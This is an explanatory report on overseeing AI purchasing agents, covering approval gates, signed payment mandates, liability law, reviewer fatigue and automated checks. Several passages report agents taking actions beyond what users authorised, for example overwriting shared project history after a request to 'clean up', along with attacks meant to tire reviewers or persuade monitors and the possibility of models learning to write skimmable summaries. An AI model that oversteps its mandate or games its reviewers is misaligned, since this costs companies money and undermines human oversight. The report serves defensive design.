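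An order for 12,000 tyres would cost €144,000, so the value limit alone would stop it. The inner tube order contains the same tenfold error but stays below the €10,000 limit, so only the quantity check catches it. To verify the changed bank account, finance should call the supplier on a number it already has, since a criminal could have put a false number on the invoice. After a refusal, an employee can still buy the software through the usual process.

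The agent must not be able to change the policy. In Wang's design, a person has to confirm any change that gives an agent more freedom, and raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan. Approving one purchase does not change the agent's limits. In *Provable Authority*, when the finance director and a second approver accept a $50,000 proposal, the agent's limit stays at $5,000.

### What the approver needs to see

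If the message read "Approve €7,500 to supplier C?", the purchasing manager would be unlikely to notice the extra zero in the inner tube order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software development, lists what a request for a decision should contain, and most of the list also suits purchasing.

| Information | What the purchasing manager sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed purchase | 3,000 single inner tubes from supplier C, €7,500, delivery by 1 March |
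| Reason for asking | Five times the largest past order |
| Evidence | Production plan for 150 bicycles, earlier orders and the supplier's quote |
| Loss at risk | €750 if the tubes go back unused, plus handling |
| Choices | Approve, reject or return for correction |
| On hold | The order and €7,500 of the budget |
| Deadline | Friday at 5 p.m., after which the request lapses without an order |

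The gate should take these facts from the company's records where it can, because a summary by the agent may repeat the error that the manager is supposed to find. The screen must also show every field that the approval covers, including the bank account and any renewal clause.

The guide recommends asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation. For example, the manager could first see the production plan and enter how many inner tubes 150 bicycles need. If she enters 300, she will easily see that the agent recommended a different number.

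This takes longer, so it isn't worthwhile for every order. Suppose it raises the share of errors she catches from 60% to 90% and the cost of a review from $6 to $12. With a 1% chance of error, the extra $6 is worth spending only if the unrecoverable loss exceeds $2,000, because 0.01 × 0.3 × $2,000 = $6.

### What purchasing departments already do

Companies have long divided purchasing among several people. One employee requests the goods, another approves the order, the warehouse confirms what arrived, and accounts pays the invoice if it matches both the order and the delivery. This separation of duties usually gives someone else a chance to catch one person's mistake or fraud.

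An approval gate gives the agent the role of the employee who requests goods, and the bicycle maker can keep the other roles much as they were. It should be especially careful about who can edit supplier records, because an agent that can add a supplier, order from it and confirm delivery bypasses the separation of roles entirely. The approver also needs enough authority for the order, since an employee who may sign for €5,000 can't validly approve one for €14,400.

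Giving each role to a different agent might protect the company much less than giving each role to a different employee, because the agents could share weaknesses, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop. Two employees can also make the same mistake, but two agents are more likely to have learned from the same training data.

Blackburn and colleagues list several old problems that their design can't prevent, including collusion between approvers, wrong data from a trusted source and an authorized person who believes a false invoice. A small company may also have too few people to separate the roles. If the bicycle maker's owner orders, approves and pays, the gate's fixed limits may be the first independent check the company has had, as long as the owner can't switch them off during a purchase.

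## Signed purchase permissions and who bears the loss

The bicycle maker's approval gate is internal, so a supplier that gets an order for 1,200 tyres from an unfamiliar agent can't tell whether the company approved it. The order might come from an impostor, or from a genuine agent exceeding its authority. An agent can prove its authority by showing the supplier a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when.

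A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the document since. The supplier still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the bicycle maker.

### Checkout and payment mandates

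Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the donation was meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group writing the payment standards.

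AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the permission into two documents. The checkout mandate proves to the seller that the agent may buy these particular goods, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain the same short code, computed from the seller's signed offer, so nobody can use the payment for a different order.

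Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, while an open mandate sets limits within which the agent can complete a purchase later. The person gives consent on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a banking app. This surface must not use a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker.

### When a person approves the final purchase

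Suppose a tyre supplier's online shop supports AP2 and the purchasing manager is at her desk. The purchase then goes through six steps:

1. The agent puts 1,200 tyres in the cart, and the shop returns a signed offer for €14,400.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted screen.
3. The manager reads the items and price and confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The screen's software signs both mandates.
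4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches its latest offer.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this offer and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

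The specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job as a mandate when a person sees the final purchase. Mandates matter more when no one is present to approve the purchase.

### When the agent completes the purchase later

In the second flow, the manager signs open mandates in advance. They might allow 1,200 tyres of either of two models, from any of four suppliers, for up to €15,000 in total, with payment by 1 March. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

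AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The agent buys them for $199. The permission expires after an hour, following the advice that open mandates last no longer than the task requires.

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Seller | The checkout mandate matches the seller's own offer, and the goods, quantity and seller are within the limits |
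| Credential provider and, where there is one, card network | Somebody they trust signed the payment mandate, and the amount, payee and date are within the limits |
| Seller's payment processor | The payment token is valid for this order |

If any of them doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as broken. It can then ask for the person to come back and approve the final purchase.

The maximum price is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. A supplier that uses an outside processor therefore needn't learn that the bicycle maker would have paid up to €15,000, and this helps the bicycle maker's agent bargain.

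An open checkout mandate can't be split across several orders, which makes it a poor fit for business purchasing. If one supplier has only 700 of the 1,200 tyres, the manager has to sign new mandates. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. It states no unit for the maximum total budget, and the example there is 1000.00. A developer who enters both in cents could set a budget 100 times too high, much as the stock agent mistook tyres for cartons.

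AP2 also relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent duplicate purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not use it for another purchase unless it gets a receipt rejecting the first. The part of the software that enforces this rule should not rely on the language model. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a fault in the agent's software could lead to two orders for the same tyres.

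### What a valid signature shows

If every party does its checks, valid mandates show that someone with a trusted key approved the purchase or its limits, that nobody altered the approval, and that the purchase fits it. The checks will still pass if the choice behind the purchase was mistaken or steered by a seller's text, for example if the manager signs for 12,000 tyres because the forecast was wrong.

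The strength of this evidence depends on who signed. In one version of AP2, an outside issuer, such as a bank, vouches for the person's credential. In another, the company that provides the agent signs after obtaining the person's consent, so the seller has to trust that company.

AP2 does not check whether the person has the authority to commit a company to €14,400. The supplier would have to learn this from another source, such as a contract that lists the employees who may place orders.

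In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to reconstruct what each of them approved. AP2 leaves payment networks to decide who is liable, and describes the combined records as evidence to help them. The specification sets no minimum period for keeping the records, so the bicycle maker should store its own copies.

### What the card networks check

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists for approved agents. The signature also shows that the request is recent and meant for this shop, but not that the customer wanted the goods.

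Mastercard's Verifiable Intent adds a record of what the consumer authorised, but Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, is closer to what the bicycle maker needs. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes how companies issue credentials to their own agents and set permitted purchases and spending limits. The system enforces both at payment, and merchants can see which business an agent is acting for. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, a simpler task than buying tyres.

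Sellers, card issuers and networks don't routinely share what a customer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give them this information. American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that it gives an approved purchase an identifier and a token before the agent buys anything, but that it had no live integrations at the time.

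### x402 and the limits that wallets enforce

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402 for agents that buy data and other online services. A website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed order to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that usually tracks the dollar. A third company, called the facilitator, submits this order to a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. The token's program checks the signature, recipient, amount and deadline before moving the money.

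The token's program doesn't read mandates, so it can enforce only the limits that the customer's digital wallet has included in the signed order. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of authorizing a payment to see which limits each one enforces. The researchers predicted from the technical rules which of nine kinds of violation each method should block. They then attempted the violations on local copies of software used for real payments, using 300 random mandates for each combination of method and violation they could test. All 31,800 attempts turned out as predicted. The table shows four of the 12 methods.

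| Method | Recipient | Amount | Deadline | Who may submit it | Which order it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited spending allowance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| x402's usual payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| x402's usual payment with the order's terms built in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the usual x402 payment, anyone who obtains the signed payment order can submit it. They can't redirect the money or take more, but they can delay the payment until the deadline. If the seller checks only the recipient and the amount, someone who obtains the order can also present it as payment for a different purchase at the same price.

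The researchers then examined 26,653 real stablecoin payments from May to November 2026, nearly all of them x402 payments where the submitter could be identified. At least 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signed order submit it. In a subsample, 40.1% overlapped in time with another payment of the same amount between the same two parties. The researchers didn't measure how often anyone exploited these gaps. The median payment was about half a cent.

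You and colleagues also built MandateLock, a small program that receives the payment and forwards it to the seller only if it matches the mandate. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. But the popular wallet MetaMask then showed the customer MandateLock's address instead of the seller's, which made the approval screen less useful. The tests covered only single payments of a fixed amount, so they don't show how well wallets would enforce the budgets and price ranges in AP2's open mandates.

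### Limiting wrong payments in a batch

An agent can also misuse permissions that were each correct when somebody signed them. Suppose the bicycle maker owes one supplier €12,000 and three others €4,000 each, and one of the four may be about to change its bank account. Before going on holiday, the finance manager approves payment to each supplier's current account and to one alternative account for each, but allows the agent to switch at most one supplier to its alternative. The supplier owed €12,000 then changes its account. The payments are due before the payment system can confirm which account is right, and an attacker has taken over the agent.

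*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) compares two ways to limit the damage. The first caps total payments to alternative accounts at €12,000, because a legitimate change of account could involve the largest payment. The attacker can still send €12,000 to the first supplier's old account and €4,000 to each of the other three suppliers' alternative accounts, so all €24,000 goes to the wrong accounts. The second allows only one payment to an alternative account, which reduces the worst case to €16,000.

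No other rule can do better without blocking a legitimate set of payments. The attacker could submit the payments that would be correct if the second supplier, not the first, had changed its account. The payment system would have to accept this permitted plan, but the first and second payments, worth €16,000, would go to the wrong accounts.

In batches of 16 to 64 payments where a quarter could be changed, limiting the number of changes instead of their value reduced the total worst-case loss by 16% to 17% on simulated transaction amounts from IBM. The reduction was 10% to 13% on amounts from the researchers' own payment scenarios, and only 2.7% in those scenarios as originally constructed. The two methods do equally well if all payments are the same size or if at least half of them may change.

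In a small test with MetaMask software, both limits let all 37 legitimate plans through, and counting changes reduced the worst loss by 13.7%. The researchers haven't tested their method with AP2. They recommend waiting for confirmation of the correct account when the deadline allows, which would prevent these losses entirely. For the bicycle maker, paying a supplier a few days late will often do less harm than sending €12,000 to the wrong account.

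### Whether a mistaken order is binding

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered 12,000 tyres and the supplier has shipped them. Contract law determines whether the bicycle maker owes the price, and payment law determines whether a bank must return money already paid.

Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Its definition of an electronic agent covers both the purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The bicycle maker therefore can't avoid the order merely because nobody read it.

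The act also has rules for errors, but they help consumers more than companies. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's electronic agent can cancel its effect if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must also report the mistake promptly and return what they received, without having benefited from it. This rule protects a cyclist who types 20 instead of 2. It doesn't clearly protect a cyclist whose own agent makes the mistake, and it doesn't cover two companies' agents trading with each other.

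Companies can agree on a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming any order above 1,500 tyres. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. However, the rule concerns errors in transmission, so it may not cover a forecast that was wrong before the agent sent the order. The bicycle maker could cover that case with a clause in its supply contract.

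Other arguments depend on what the supplier knew. Under general US contract law, a court may cancel a contract for one side's serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. An employee who exceeds a private spending limit can also bind the company, if the company led the seller to believe that the employee had authority. A mandate that limits the order to 1,200 tyres could therefore help the bicycle maker. If the supplier accepts an order for 12,000, it can hardly claim that it relied on the agent's authority.

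A company probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about a bereavement discount, the tribunal understood the airline to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts. The case also concerned false information given to a consumer, not a purchase by an agent.

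### Recovering a payment in the United States

US payment law protects payers far more against thieves than against their own agents. The table shows how rules written before AI agents existed would likely apply to them.

| Payment | If a thief uses the agent's login | If the agent itself buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | Loss usually capped at $50 or $500 if the consumer reports it in time | Consumer probably bears the loss |
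| Consumer's credit card (Regulation Z) | Loss capped at $50 | Consumer probably bears the loss, unless the seller also made an error |
| Company's credit card (part of Regulation Z) | Loss capped at $50, unless a company with at least ten employee cards has agreed otherwise | Company probably bears the loss |
| Company's bank transfer (UCC Article 4A) | Company often bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | Company probably bears the loss |

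Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, treats a payment as unauthorised if another person made it without authority and the consumer got no benefit. But according to its official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, so a court might treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, or treat the company that provides it as the person with access. Either way, a cyclist whose agent bought the wrong tyres would probably struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised.

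Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A consumer could use this right if the agent ordered 28-inch tyres and the shop sent 26-inch ones, but not if the agent ordered the wrong size and the shop delivered it.

American Express plans to cover some of these losses voluntarily. It says it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated instructions. ABC Money reports that customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and that the protection may not apply to subjective instructions such as "best". The card networks' ordinary dispute rules may also shift a loss to the seller even where the law doesn't.

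Companies have less protection, because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts and most of Regulation Z doesn't cover their cards. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a pilot had charged about $89,000 of fuel to a company's card for flights the company hadn't authorised. A US appeals court held that the company had given him apparent authority by letting him use the card, so the $50 cap didn't apply. A bank could make the same argument if the bicycle maker gave a card to a purchasing agent.

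Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers most bank transfers between companies. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order as the customer's, even if nobody authorised it. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone the customer had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through the customer's own systems. A company whose own agent sent the order will rarely be able to prove this.

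A bank may also rely on the account number in a payment order if it doesn't know that the number and name belong to different people, which makes a changed bank account especially dangerous. For mistakes such as duplicate payments or wrong amounts, Article 4A lets a company and its bank agree on a detection procedure. If the company follows it and the bank doesn't, the bank may have to bear the loss from an error that the procedure would have caught. The bicycle maker would still have to settle the contract with its supplier.

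### The position in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the provider's record that somebody used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. Payment providers and business customers can agree not to apply this rule. The UK has similar rules but doesn't allow the smallest businesses to opt out in this way. A mandate could be stronger evidence than that record, because it contains the amount and payee the customer approved, or the limits on them.

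Once the customer has consented, payment law doesn't help much if the agent chose badly. Consumers in the EU and the UK can still cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a cyclist can return the wrong tyres whether the agent or the cyclist made the mistake. Companies don't have this right, so the bicycle maker needs a right of return in its contract.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, noted in a 2025 discussion paper that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue one for damages. The bicycle maker could try to recover its loss from the agent's developer, but software contracts often limit the developer's liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for a bad purchase.

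### What courts have yet to decide

No widely reported court decision has settled who bears the loss when two companies' language-model agents agree on a mistaken purchase. The closest case may be *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, the trading platform, reversed the trades, and the majority held that it had no right to. The majority assessed whether B2C2 knew of the other traders' mistake by looking at what its programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake.

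This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer can usually explain why it made a trade. But perhaps nobody at the tyre supplier considered what its sales agent would do with an order for 12,000 tyres. The agent might have had records, which no employee had looked at, showing that the bicycle maker had never ordered more than 1,500. A court would have to decide whether those records gave the supplier reason to know of the mistake.

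Courts also haven't settled how much weight a signed mandate has if the person approved broad limits and the agent made a poor choice within them. The bicycle maker and its suppliers don't have to wait for an answer, because their contracts can state who may sign mandates, which orders a person at the supplier must confirm, and who pays for returned tyres.

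## When human approval stops catching errors

The bicycle maker's approval policy relies on a person to catch bad orders, and the earlier cost calculation assumed that this reviewer catches 60% of them. Real reviewers may catch far fewer, and the company may not find out, because a missed error and a correct order both appear in its records as approved.

### Why reviewers start to miss errors

Suppose a large retailer's agents send one purchasing manager 400 requests a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take her more than 13 hours. If she worked eight hours without a break, she would have 72 seconds for each.

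Suppose 1% of requests are bad orders and each review costs $6, including the cost of the delay. If fatigue cuts a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 20%, a review is worth its cost only when a bad order would cause an unrecoverable loss of more than $3,000, up from $1,000. If she reviews 400 requests a day, four are bad on average, and she now misses 3.2 of them instead of 1.6.

The Basware executive writes in TechRadar that a person who gets a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime just approves them without reviewing them. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

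Reviewers also miss errors when a request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request didn't give users enough information to judge it, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80, the action went ahead without review, in some cases because users had turned on automatic approval of everything to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

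The bicycle maker's buyer has plenty of time to review tyre orders, since the company places only about 40 a year. Her difficulty is that the agent is usually right. With a 1% error rate, she would see a bad order about once every two and a half years, after approving roughly a hundred good ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Because trusting the agent is reasonable on almost every order, the habit is hard to break when an order is wrong.

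She may also lose the skill to recognise a bad order. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A buyer who hasn't negotiated with a tyre supplier for three years may no longer know what a good price is, and a new buyer may never learn. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. The buyer could place every tenth tyre order herself.

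The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, so the user has to keep track of a whole plan. This difference is real, but the paper's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, and it reports no measurements of skill loss among buyers.

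They also describe how poor reviews could make agents worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training a model, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't claim to have observed this.

### What studies of approval have measured

Most of the available data concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. They may be reading plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

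A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The swap changed only the text of the request, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 13.6% of sessions. This catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the retailer's example, a 5% catch rate would raise the review threshold to $12,000.

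The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

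Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of work in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Along with the higher rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

There is much less evidence about purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The table compares the results for three ways of giving permission.

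| How participants gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | Approved a $25 lounge pass when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% | 12 of 34 | 11 of 34 |
| A model allowed eight actions and asked about ten, including all seven unrequested ones | 54% | 22 of 44 | 17 of 44 |
| Set a rule in advance for each kind of action: allow, ask or never | 40% | 19 of 31 | 19 of 31 |

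Eighteen requests are too few for fatigue to explain much of this. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including insurance that some participants may have wanted. Participants also spent no real money and acted as consumers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a company's buyer would approve a bad order.

Participants in the last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People in all three groups reported feeling in control. Much of the bicycle maker's policy also sends decisions to a person, and each such rule protects the company only if that person sometimes refuses. If the company knows it would never accept an exclusivity clause, the gate should reject it automatically.

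No one seems to have published what share of errors people catch when they approve orders from companies' purchasing agents, and it could be higher or lower than the share programmers catch. A programmer usually approves steps in a task she set herself, and can run tests afterwards. A purchasing manager may be approving an order for another department and know less about what it is for. But the approval screen can show her the quantity and price next to those of earlier orders, which may make a mistake easier to see than in a line of code.

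### The case for letting agents do more alone

If reviewers catch few errors, a company has reason to drop some reviews, since they cost money, delay orders and may add nothing but a signature. An executive at the software company Gearset argues in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?* that a team producing 40 changes instead of ten may only have moved the queue to the review stage. If a person has to check every decision, the company needs more reviewers as its agents do more work.

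Approval delays do more harm when agents trade with each other. A supplier's agent might offer a price for ten minutes, and the offer could lapse while the manager who must approve it is at lunch. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has called it unrealistic to have a person in the loop for every action.

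Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would slow work down without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to make sure that people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Gearset and Anthropic both sell products that benefit from greater autonomy, but the low catch rates support their argument.

Monitoring suits programming better than purchasing, however. A programmer can often stop an agent halfway and undo its edits, but once a supplier has accepted an order, stopping the agent doesn't cancel it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public service appear irreversible, but this is weak evidence about purchasing, because nearly half of the actions are in software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each make up no more than a few percent. Anthropic also acknowledges that checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort.

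### Fewer reviews, chosen better

A company can also respond to overload by asking for fewer, more carefully chosen approvals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does something similar. He lets the automated check review actions in his own coding work, but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams.

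Suppose the retailer's manager catches 60% of bad orders if she reviews 150 requests a day, but only 20% if she reviews all 400.

| What the manager reviews | Time needed | Bad orders caught per day, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 requests | 13 hours 20 minutes | 0.8 |
| 150 chosen at random | 5 hours | 0.9 |
| 150 chosen by risk, containing three of the four bad orders | 5 hours | 1.8 |

Reviewing a random selection of requests catches slightly more bad orders than reviewing all of them, and a good selection doubles the number caught. But these figures depend on her staying alert for 150 requests. If she can manage only 50, a random selection catches 0.3 bad orders a day, so the company has to be much better at picking out risky requests. In the best case in the table, 2.2 bad orders a day still go through, and only spending limits cap what they cost.

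*Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a similar result from a simulation with 125 coding-agent actions. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions, and rose to 57% when the reviewer saw every action. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

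In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed ten requests blocked no more of the unrequested actions than those who reviewed all 18. Sending fewer requests may prevent fatigue, but it doesn't give reviewers the information or motivation to refuse.

### What the alternatives miss

Reviewing only the exceptions that the gate sends to a person saves the most time, but it misses errors that look ordinary. Suppose the bicycle maker has switched to 29-inch wheels and the agent reorders 28-inch tyres from the usual supplier, in the usual quantity and at the usual price. The policy would send this order to a person only if it was too expensive. Exception review therefore works only as well as the rules that define an exception, and somebody has to update those rules when the business changes.

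Random samples can reveal such errors because they include orders that no rule selected. A reviewer who examines an order after delivery can also compare it with what arrived and what the factory used. But the money may already be gone by then, and a sample easily misses a rare mistake. If the retailer checks 20 of its 400 daily orders, it has a 95% chance of missing a single disastrous one. Sampling is much better at detecting a persistent fault. If a software update causes errors in 10% of orders, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The retailer should also sample orders that a person approved, to find out what its reviewers miss.

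A company can test its reviewers directly by planting errors in the orders they check, but it needs a safeguard that stops the false orders from being placed if somebody approves them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, different work or more training. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who spots every extra zero might still accept a false invoice from a criminal.

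A company could also track whether reviews get shorter or refusals get rarer, without planting anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff performance. Reviewers may also change their behaviour to suit the measure, for example by refusing a few good orders to look careful.

Capping each reviewer's load should help with fatigue, especially if the company adds breaks and rotates people between tasks. But it doesn't help with errors that a fresh reviewer would miss. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The company also has to decide what happens to requests above the cap. If they wait, urgent orders are late, and if they go through automatically, the cap becomes a way to bypass review. A cap also achieves little if managers reward reviewers for the number of orders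 they process.

A second model can check commands without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the model missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16.

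The model did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would block one or two good orders a day at the retailer.

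In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the shared project history. A model reviewing purchases could treat "sort out the spring tyres" as permission for a three-year contract. Checking the order against a written mandate would be safer than inferring consent from a conversation.

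Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also hides the agent's search results, which may contain malicious instructions. The reviewing model therefore can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A purchasing reviewer set up the same way couldn't check whether the figure of 12,000 tyres came from the production plan. The bicycle maker's gate could supply the plan from its own records, but if the plan contains the same misread figure, both models may accept it because their errors are correlated.

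Anthropic says its automated check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high. At the bicycle maker, a model could check every inner tube order while the buyer reviews the few orders that would be hard to undo, such as tyres printed with the company's name.

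## Stopping a failure that has begun to spread

Even if a model checks every inner tube order and a person checks the risky tyre orders, some bad orders will get through. If the fault that caused them persists, the agents will keep placing bad orders until something stops them.

### Why checking each order doesn't limit the total

Suppose forty bicycle makers all use the database that wrongly lists one tyre supplier as closed. To be safe, each maker's agent orders 300 extra tyres from another supplier. At €12 a tyre, the order costs €3,600, so it passes the maker's approval gate and stays well within its 30-day limit. Together, the agents order 12,000 tyres that nobody needs. The suppliers buy rubber to make them. When somebody corrects the database, all forty agents cut their next orders.

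No company here has all the figures. Each maker knows about its own 300 tyres, each supplier knows about the orders it received, and the database company sees no orders. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, sees a similar danger in payments and investment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's finding that many agents could speed up movements of money even if each one worked as intended, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

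### How much agents can spend before they stop

A company can at least limit its own total. The most its agents can commit before a halt is

number of agents × spending rate per agent × time to halt

If a retailer has fifty purchasing agents that can each spend $2,000 an hour, and it takes three hours to stop them, they can spend $300,000 before they stop. This assumes that all fifty fail at once and spend as fast as they can, which is plausible if they share a model or a database.

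The time to halt runs from the first bad order until the last agent stops. Suppose the failure loses $100,000 an hour, and staff need two hours to notice it, 45 minutes to agree on a halt and 15 minutes to carry it out. An instant off switch would save $25,000, but an alarm that alerts staff after 30 minutes would save $150,000.

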